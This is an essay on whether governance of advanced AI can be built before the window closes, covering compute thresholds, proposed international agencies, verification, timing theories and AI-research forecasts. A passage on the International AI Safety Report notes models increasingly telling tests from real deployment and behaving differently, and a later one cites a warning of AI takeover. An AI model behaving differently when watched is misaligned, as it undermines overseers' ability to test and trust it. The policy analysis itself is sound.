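# Can governance for advanced AI be built within a few years?

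## What would have to be built, and what "in time" means

The governance of advanced AI consists of the laws, public agencies, technical methods and international agreements through which governments try to control the development and use of the most capable AI systems. Parts of it exist. The European Union has an AI Act, several governments run institutes that test AI models, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. Larger parts, such as an international inspectorate for data centres, are still proposals. Researchers disagree about how long governments have to build the rest before the technology advances or spreads too far for governments to control it effectively.

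Advanced AI means AI systems at least as capable as today's best, including systems that could do most AI research themselves. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training is the long calculation, on many thousands of specialised chips, that turns data into a working model. The amount of calculation is usually called compute. Regulatory capacity is the legal powers, staff, money, information and technical methods a regulator needs to do its job.

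Lead time runs from the decision to build an institution or mechanism to its first effective use. The governance window is the time governments have left to set up a given form of governance and have it work. Governance is built "in time" if the lead time is shorter than the window. Both the lead time and the window depend on what governments are trying to build.

### The jobs to be done

To govern frontier developers, governments have to set rules, get information from the companies, test their models, enforce the rules and, where rival powers are involved, check on other states.

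Rules for advanced AI must specify which models they cover. They commonly do this with a training compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that it would be better to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, whereas a company knows its compute budget before training. Belfield saw 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) emerging as the standard threshold.

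Information is harder to get. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, says that outsiders mostly don't know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Government testing would close some of this gap if the tests were good, but so far they are not very good. The report says that test scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that models have become more likely to tell a test from real deployment and to behave differently in the two.

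Enforcement requires a sanction that developers fear. Belfield suggests withholding chips, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. Verification is the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that almost any lasting restraint eventually needs it, because a state that slows its own developers alone risks falling behind its rivals.

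### Four institutions, from modest to ambitious

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, sets out four institutions, each with a sequence of steps.

The more modest proposals are for domestic regulation. At first, companies would notify their government before a large training run, and later they would also submit a risk assessment. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches. Security requirements would tighten, auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres, and a regulator could eventually refuse the release of a model that failed independent tests.

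An International AI Agency would come next, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safeguards for nuclear facilities and inspects them. Belfield would build it from the national testing institutes and AI summits that already existed in 2024. Shared tests would develop into common standards, followed by remote monitoring and then trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency power to enforce its standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the IAEA. The agreement could start as a registry of advanced chips, which would need reports from only six companies. Audits and security features on the chips would follow. Eventually, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that failed the agency's standards.

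The most ambitious of the four is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Belfield ranks the partnership above a purely private or purely national project for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below both for feasibility.

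Belfield accepts that all this "may take years or decades" but is reassured that the steps are small and the first ones have already been taken. That is now less reassuring for the domestic stage. One of its foundations was US Executive Order 14110, which the United States has since revoked, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. When a government acts quickly by decree, a later government can also undo the step quickly.

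The proposal also stops short of what some people think necessary. Belfield expects an agency of US allies, without China. Barnett describes a regime in which states prohibit all training above a compute threshold, gather every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would weaken the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. The natural founders would be the United States and China, each bringing its allies. Progress among US allies alone would not automatically lead to such a regime.

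### The stages of building an institution

Institutions of any size must go through roughly the same stages. Political leaders decide to build the institution, a legislature or treaty gives it a legal mandate, and someone funds it. It then hires people, works out its methods, and eventually uses its powers against an unwilling company or state. Lead time covers all these stages, so the date a law passes or a treaty takes effect is a poor guide to when the institution will be useful.

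The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a fair example. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. By Belfield's account, its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

The political decision may be the least predictable stage. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a 2026 essay on global AI governance, holds that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". It points to the IAEA, which followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to the taboo on chemical weapons, which owes much to the trenches of the First World War. Its warning case is climate change, a slow crisis that has led to little action even though the science is fairly clear. Lead time starts with the decision, so it doesn't include years spent waiting for a crisis, but those years still reduce the time available.

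Funding for AI regulators depends on the country and the year, as does their staffing, which varies widely. Finding methods to test systems is a difficulty more specific to AI. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A regulator could therefore have a mandate, a budget and staff but no adequate test to apply.

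The stages can overlap, though. The national testing institutes began developing methods before most governments had any law under which to use them, and Belfield's plan relies heavily on this. Overlapping the stages is probably the easiest way to shorten the lead time, since nobody has to agree to the final institution in advance.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

People who argue about whether AI governance is feasible often mean different things by "feasible". A measure can be technically possible, meaning that a working method exists; administratively possible, meaning that a real agency with a plausible budget could run it; or politically likely. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mostly about environmental and safety regulation, similarly divides the capacity to control a technology into technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the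 ability to build political support.

A proposal is often feasible technically, administratively or politically without being feasible in the other ways. A chip registry that needs reports from six large companies is technically easy and takes little administration, so any obstacle to it is political. Proving to a rival that one has deleted every copy of a dangerous model is a technical problem that Barnett calls unsolved, and goodwill between presidents would not solve it. Belfield's ranking defines "feasible" as having a sufficient chance of actually happening, and the allied partnership's low mark there has nothing to do with chips or engineers.

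*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) measured something close to political likelihood by itself. It used a policy Delphi, in which a panel of experts rates how desirable and how probable various statements are over several rounds of questionnaires. Most of the experts found it highly desirable that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, but rated the probability considerably lower. They also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development of ever larger models for safety reasons.

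The panel considered only European AI governance, and it rated how politically likely such instruments were, not whether they would work. Political likelihood can also change faster than other kinds of feasibility. Barnett sorts obstacles to restraint by how easily governments could reverse them, and classes states' refusal to accept verification and AI companies' lobbying power as reversible, but progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. A better training method can't be withdrawn once it is published, whereas leaders who reject inspections this year might accept them after a bad scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

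### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Most claims that governance will come too late rest on two old ideas about technology and law. The first is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) attributes this to how legal institutions work rather than to lazy legislators.

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In February 2026, they reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier.

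The paper's example of the damage is the compute threshold. Lawmakers who chose thresholds assumed that a model's power depended mainly on the compute used to train it. Developers then got large gains from inference-time scaling, which means letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers. A model below the threshold can now do things that the drafters would have expected only from models above it, so the rule, though still in force, catches less than it was meant to. It remains useful because more training compute still improves models too, and a statute that let the regulator adjust the threshold would suffer less. The paper also notes that China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to implement measures such as safety evaluations, transparency disclosures and incident reporting.

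The other idea, the Collingridge dilemma, comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. It holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and that the technology is hard to change once those effects are clear. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the second half from his 1980 book: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

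The car is the standard example. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and by then manufacturers and others had a stake in the car as it was. Societies did eventually control the pollution. The article argues that the dilemma is real but people have often overcome it, particularly when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as with exhaust gas, which follows the same chemistry whatever engine produces it.

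Two of the article's qualifications matter more for AI than the eventual success it describes. Catching up late counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also lists, among the risks that societies have managed badly, those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI models fairly well.

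The two ideas call for different remedies. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's first difficulty, and might only produce the wrong law sooner. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed.

### Different goals, different windows

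A law that makes frontier developers publish their safety tests has a different deadline from a verified international halt to AI development. The law needs identifiable companies within reach of a court, a condition that could hold for a long time, even in a world full of AI chips. A halt is feasible only while chips are few and concentrated enough to find, dangerous models are expensive to train, and nobody has already trained one. The last condition matters because, as Barnett notes, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on a handful.

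The amount of computation needed for training is the most uncertain condition. In the estimates that Barnett collects, algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods, has cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is still a big industrial undertaking. At the high rate it would need about 5 × 10²⁰, which is less than Belfield's figure for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The high-rate figure is not a forecast, but the range is so wide that no one can say how long a compute threshold will keep working.

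Barnett argues that milder goals don't all have longer windows, because slowing AI development, or steering it towards safer methods, takes largely the same monitoring as halting it if governments want to be sure that everyone complies. I think this is sound as far as it goes. Governments have more time if they accept less assurance, as in a regime that rests on legal liability or on companies' own reports. Similarly, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges existing mechanisms sufficient for reporting and licensing, but not for enforcing a treaty between strategic competitors. Treaty enforcement, which has the most fragile window, also has the longest lead time. The mechanisms for it would need 18 months to 4 years of development and then about 4 years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

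Sources disagree about when the window begins and ends. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) starts it at the first credible evidence of dangerous capabilities and ends it when developers deploy them. That definition excludes anything governments do before the evidence arrives, although that work may decide the outcome. Barnett asks instead whether governments could still impose restraint later if they came to want it, which makes the present part of the window. The end of the window is even less clear. A point of no return is a development after which a given form of governance can no longer be made to work, and Barnett concedes that none of the likely candidates has a clear point of no return. Governments might recognise it only after it has passed.

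### The evidence there is

*Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the literature, treats when governance is viable as one of the field's basic unknowns. The work it surveys ranges from expert forecasts and historical cases to abstract models and wargames. Forecasts and expert surveys of AI progress provide evidence about the length of the window. Evidence about lead time comes from the histories of earlier regulators and treaties, the record of AI laws and talks so far, studies of what regulators can do with their staff and budgets, and engineers' estimates for verification. Evidence about the political decision comes from the public and official response to AI in 2026 and from simulation games in which people play out a crisis. Theories of timing address how to act when the length of the window and the lead time are both unknown.

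These do not combine into a single measurement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* conjectures that the window for AI is shorter than the time earlier arms treaties took, but admits that the comparison is weak because it sets observed times against a guess about the future.

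## Theories of when to act: early, late or by preparing

In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The idea comes from the study of investment. A firm considering a factory it could never sell should usually want more than a small expected profit before it commits, because by waiting it may learn that the factory would lose money. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, summarizes this literature and repeats its warning that a postponed decision is a real option only if whoever holds it has a credible right to act later, can lose only a limited amount in the meantime, and will still have a meaningful decision to make.

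Both sides in the dispute over AI governance appeal to option value. People who would wait to regulate think rules are hard to undo, and people who would act now think the technology is hard to undo. Climate economists have a similar argument. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a version in which waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI changes faster than the climate and tests of it are still poor, so by this reasoning the case for acting early looks fairly good. Most of the disagreement is about what the early action should be, which this reasoning doesn't settle.

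### The case that the window is closing

Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development later, but doesn't call for a halt today. The regime Barnett has in mind would ban training above a compute threshold and monitor data centres, but would let people go on using existing models as long as none of them was "catastrophically dangerous". That term includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that automates AI research can therefore count as dangerous even if it could not hurt anyone directly.

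Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take the option away and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer inference | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
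| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

Most of the obstacles Barnett rates as reversible are political, while all of those rated almost impossible to reverse are technical. The obstacles also make one another worse. Untracked chips matter more once developers can split a training run across many small clusters, and more still as algorithms improve. Governments could limit AI research by tracking the fairly small number of people able to advance it, but that would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

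The erosion of thresholds is the only part of the argument that can be roughly calculated. If algorithmic progress divides the computation needed for a given capability by *k* each year, that computation falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *k* years. This takes about 2.1 years at the low end of the range Barnett cites (*k* = 3) and about 7 months at the high end (*k* = 60). If a legislature sets a threshold today and the law takes effect in two years, developers would by then need between 9 and 3,600 times less computation for the same capability than the drafters assumed.

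In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, and governments probably could no longer govern AI through compute. If such a model took 10,000 chips today, the number would have to fall tenfold four times to reach one. That would take about 8.4 years at the low rate and a little over two at the high one, assuming that the training run lasted as long as before and chips didn't improve. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring more and smaller clusters under inspection. They could also slow the decline by restricting research, and Barnett thinks they would have to if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

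Barnett argues that governments can't see a point of no return coming. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Developers also don't know before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for clearer signals.

That conclusion depends on the threshold being invisible, the loss being irreversible and early measures being cheap. Invisibility alone is not enough, because the threshold could be far off or already behind us. Barnett's measures include finding existing stocks of chips, building location tracking into new ones, and selling small buyers access to cloud computing instead of chips. Governments would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated, make developers report on capabilities, and exchange information with rivals.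 Barnett calls the costs relatively small but does not estimate them, and they might not be small for buyers who had to rent from a few cloud companies. The reversibility ratings are also judgements without probabilities or dates, so the paper makes it plausible that the window is closing but gives little idea of how fast.

### Going slower in order to learn

Governments could also limit the speed of AI development without stopping it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this idea mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A firm decides how far to scale it up and can't scale it back down. People learn about the technology by using it on a larger scale and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or captures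 too much of the gain.

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out the path it would choose using only its own information, sets that path as a ceiling, and revises it as evidence comes in. The firm may go slower than the ceiling. Going slower lets it keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and society does at least as well, in expectation, when the firm does this. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later if it had not bound itself in advance. This is useful for governments, which usually can't bind their successors.

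The proof supports the intuition that going slower yields information, but it does not show that a government could impose the limit. The model has one firm, one regulator and no rival country, and the regulator can set, revise and enforce the limit at no cost. A real regulator would first need the staff, information and legal powers to do so, which take time to acquire.

### Preparing to regulate: radical optionality

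In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose building the capacity to govern AI now and putting off most of the rules. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide this oversight take years to build. Their strategy resembles the pilot project in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. A company that runs a pilot can still decide later, just as it could if it simply waited, but it also learns something and builds ability in the meantime.

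Many of the measures concern information. Developers would publish safety information that is not commercially sensitive and report the rest to a national agency. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety policies were adequate and whether it followed them. Employees who told the government about serious dangers would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would share test results with close allies and among their own agencies, so that secure channels would already be in place in an emergency.

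The other measures would strengthen the government itself. Congress would authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, by statute and increase its funding. Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need, and could keep a reserve of industry specialists to call on in a crisis. The government would write voluntary security standards for frontier developers and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Congress would also hold off on preempting state law, or overriding it with federal law, until it had decided on a federal approach.

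Winter and Bullock want whatever rules exist to be easy to change. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a leading reasoning model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold, but an agency could have changed it much faster.

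Winter and Bullock expect all this to cost companies very little. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth many times its cost, because the transition would matter so much.

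This argument would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so it can't help a government decide which to fund first. Money may not be the tightest constraint either. Winter and Bullock themselves say that governments struggle to hire AI experts and that Congress seldom passes laws. If a legislature uses its one chance to act on the wrong measure, a bigger budget won't give it another.

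They also consider the objection that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them, or that a government will abuse them. They respond that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to concentrate power in its own hands. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic as an example of the danger. In that dispute, the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

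It is harder to know when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need was clear, but if Barnett is right, the need may become clear only after regulation is no longer possible. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a specified condition occurs. Somebody would still have to choose a condition that tests could detect early enough.

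Preparation alone also does little to keep later action possible. A well-staffed agency can't control a model that is already on thousands of private computers. Of Winter and Bullock's measures, better security against model theft does the most to prevent this. Barnett's proposals address it more directly by keeping chips countable and chip-making concentrated. Governments could adopt both sets of measures, but Winter and Bullock do not want a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centres, and in April 2026 they saw no realistic chance of either becoming law soon in the United States or Europe.

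### The case for waiting or doing less

The usual argument for waiting is that early rules tend to be bad. Winter and Bullock themselves make this argument against people who want strict regulation now. They cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which addressed home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also blame the overregulation of nuclear power for keeping cheap, clean energy off the market and so probably causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Such rules are hard to remove even after they stop making sense.

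These cases show that premature regulation can be useless or very harmful, but a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens. The taping law mostly stopped mattering, while the nuclear rules kept raising costs for decades. An obsolete disclosure rule would probably be more like the taping law, and a licensing system that kept useful products off the market would be more like the nuclear rules.

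Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders but have little hope of controlling its development worldwide. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives three reasons for doubting global control. Inspectors have nothing distinctive to look for, because a data centre that trains AI resembles one that does other work. States abandon agreements once compliance becomes expensive, as they have with targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and the military value of AI makes cheating even more tempting. Finally, voters will not accept restraint for long, because AI has too many peaceful benefits in fields such as medicine, farming and education.

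The point about inspection fits small models better than frontier ones. Koonin writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers is indistinguishable from forecasting the weather. But Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. Koonin's description could become true of dangerous models too if algorithms kept improving and chips kept spreading. Barnett expects roughly that situation once the window has closed, while Koonin writes as if it already existed.

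Koonin's argument about benefits is harder to answer. Barnett's regime would let doctors and farmers keep the models they have, which would make a halt easier to accept at first. But they would miss out on the better models that would otherwise have followed, and that loss would grow as the halt went on, so a restraint agreement might be harder to maintain than to sign.

Koonin still recommends some action. Frontier developers in the United States would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect in confidence. The government would strengthen its defences against AI-enabled attacks, try to keep the country at the frontier, and seek narrow international agreements on uses such as the design of biological weapons. It would also fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will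 behave. This research gives waiting some option value, since regulators might later be able to check things they can't check now. Much of the list overlaps with radical optionality. The proposals of Koonin's Hoover colleagues differ more from it. Niall Ferguson has called for a rapid US-China détente based on AI arms control, while Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and others have proposed an allied defence programme.

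Some critics worry more about the power of regulators than about delay. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that rules on developing models, rather than on using them, could create a severe imbalance of power and might be impossible to undo. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* similarly argues against control of the world's compute, because whoever ran such a system would hold enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian society permanent.

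Governments already control nuclear material without having become totalitarian, so strict control of a dangerous technology doesn't have to end that way. But many more people use computers than uranium, and Barnett's regime might require officials to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The risk of totalitarianism is a much stronger objection to that regime than to a duty to report safety tests. It also makes irreversibility an argument against acting early, because a government that acts early to keep one option open could close others for good.

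### Bostrom's argument from lives lost

Delay also does harm, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

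The choice is less stark if people can wait for safety research. In Bostrom's basic timing model, about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year, and waiting is worthwhile until another year of those deaths would outweigh the benefit of another year of safety research. If a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait is about eight months, and at 5% there is none.

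Most people will think it reckless to accept a 19% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends heavily on counting only the interests of people alive now. He leaves the wider view for future work, but notes that his 2003 paper counted future generations and found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but one critic in an online discussion of the paper expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration.

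More elaborate versions of the model bear more directly on governance. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many of these versions, the best plan is to move quickly until that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

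Bostrom's plan puts the pause just after the event Barnett most wants to prevent. By then the dangerous model exists, and its owner can't prove that every copy is gone. The plan could still work if the developer kept the model secure and somebody could hold back its release. A leading company could pause by itself, but only until a competitor caught up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. A longer pause would probably need a government ready to act quickly, so even someone who accepts the case for speed has reason to build regulatory capacity beforehand.

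Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Several of these are problems with weak or partial pauses, and a regime that also restricted chips and research would avoid some of them. But it would need more intrusive controls, which would increase the danger of concentrated power.

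### What a shorter lead time is worth

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much speed might matter. Suppose the window for some institution has a 20% chance of closing within two years and a 50% chance of closing within five. If the chance rises evenly in between, it reaches 40% at four years. An institution that takes four years to build then has a 60% chance of being ready in time. Cutting the time to two years raises that chance to 80%.

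The even rise is a simplifying assumption. A single event, such as the release of a dangerous model, could close the window suddenly. If the whole increase from 20% to 50% came in the third year, the slower institution would have a 50% chance of being ready in time, 30 percentage points lower than the faster one. If it all came in the fifth year, both would have an 80% chance, so building faster would make no difference.

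The calculation also counts an institution as working once it is ready, but rushed rules may be worse. With the original numbers, the faster institution comes out ahead only if its chance of working, once built, is more than three-quarters of the slower one's (60 ÷ 80). A government could probably meet that standard with a simple reporting rule, but it would be harder with a new inspectorate that had to invent its methods as it went along. The three-quarters threshold also leaves out any damage that a bad rule does while it is in force.

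Finally, lead time and window are not independent. Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban on advanced AI. A fast and very public move towards a ban could therefore shorten the window, while tighter control of chip exports could lengthen it. If governments build institutions quickly mainly after a crisis, short lead times will be most common where AI has already done serious harm and the window is more likely to have closed. The 80% figure would then be too high for the cases in which governments acted within two years.

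## What forecasters and surveyed experts expect

Nobody has measured the chance that the window for governing advanced AI will close within two years, or within five. Forecasters mostly date something easier to define, such as the point at which AI can do AI research, and leave readers to work out what governments could still do by then. Some surveys ask experts whether governments will be ready. Both the forecasts and the surveys show what informed people believe, even when a date comes from a mathematical model, because people choose the model's inputs.

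### From coding tests to dates

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts and updates them every few months. Its best-known milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

The project's AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, started from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR gives AI agents software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds, say, 80% of the time. The forecasters estimate how fast the horizon is doubling and how long it would have to be for an Automated Coder. They convert that requirement into effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency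 of the methods. The AI Futures Model then simulates how effective compute will grow as companies add chips and researchers and as AI speeds up the research. Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain quantity, so the result is a spread of dates.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best models reached an 80% time horizon of three hours in April 2026. At about that time, Kokotajlo thought a horizon of one year would be enough for an Automated Coder. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is about 9.4 doublings away. At his estimate of four months per doubling, a simple extrapolation gives a date of mid-2029, while his actual median was mid-2028. The full model can give earlier dates because it allows for AI speeding up research and for each doubling being easier than the last.

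In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that the parameter behind the second assumption could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

In August 2026 the project gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

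People disagree about the starting figure. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If uplift in August was really 1.1 and everything else stayed the same, the date would slip to autumn 2029.

### How the dates have moved

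*AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. These dates are later than the scenario's partly because, as Todd points out, the scenario showed the forecasters' single most likely path. That path comes earlier than their median because the possible delays are much longer than the possible time savings.

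Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts again within about three months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. They cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 because METR had revised its tests and new models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, based more on judgement than measurement, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

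The forecasts in the August update were only slightly shorter. At that point Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is more advanced, and reaching it means a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

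All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. It was later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

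The simple extrapolations deserve more weight than the February date. The model behind that date gave a probability of under 4% to something its makers believe happened within three months. Something was wrong with the model, and they had not identified the flaw when they published. Selecting the runs that happen to fit doesn't correct the flaw.

Much also depends on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which outsiders can't fully check. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to narrow the range of 1.3 to 3, but they are no reason to dismiss the report, because METR was free to say what kind of material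 was missing and to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Other people revised their forecasts after reading the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these revisions, along with the views of many sceptics. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because one report prompted so many of the revisions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had a separate basis.

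Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson finds strong support for the first claim in the METR report and moderate support for the second. A roughly twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power refutes the view that such shortages would slow progress from the start, but they could still slow it later. The first claim affects when the window for building governance might start to close, and the second affects how quickly it would close.

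### Other forecasts and their record

Kwa's February 2026 model for METR has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizon. Kwa assumes that human researchers do only the tasks AI can't. If AI has automated a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest and finish them 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

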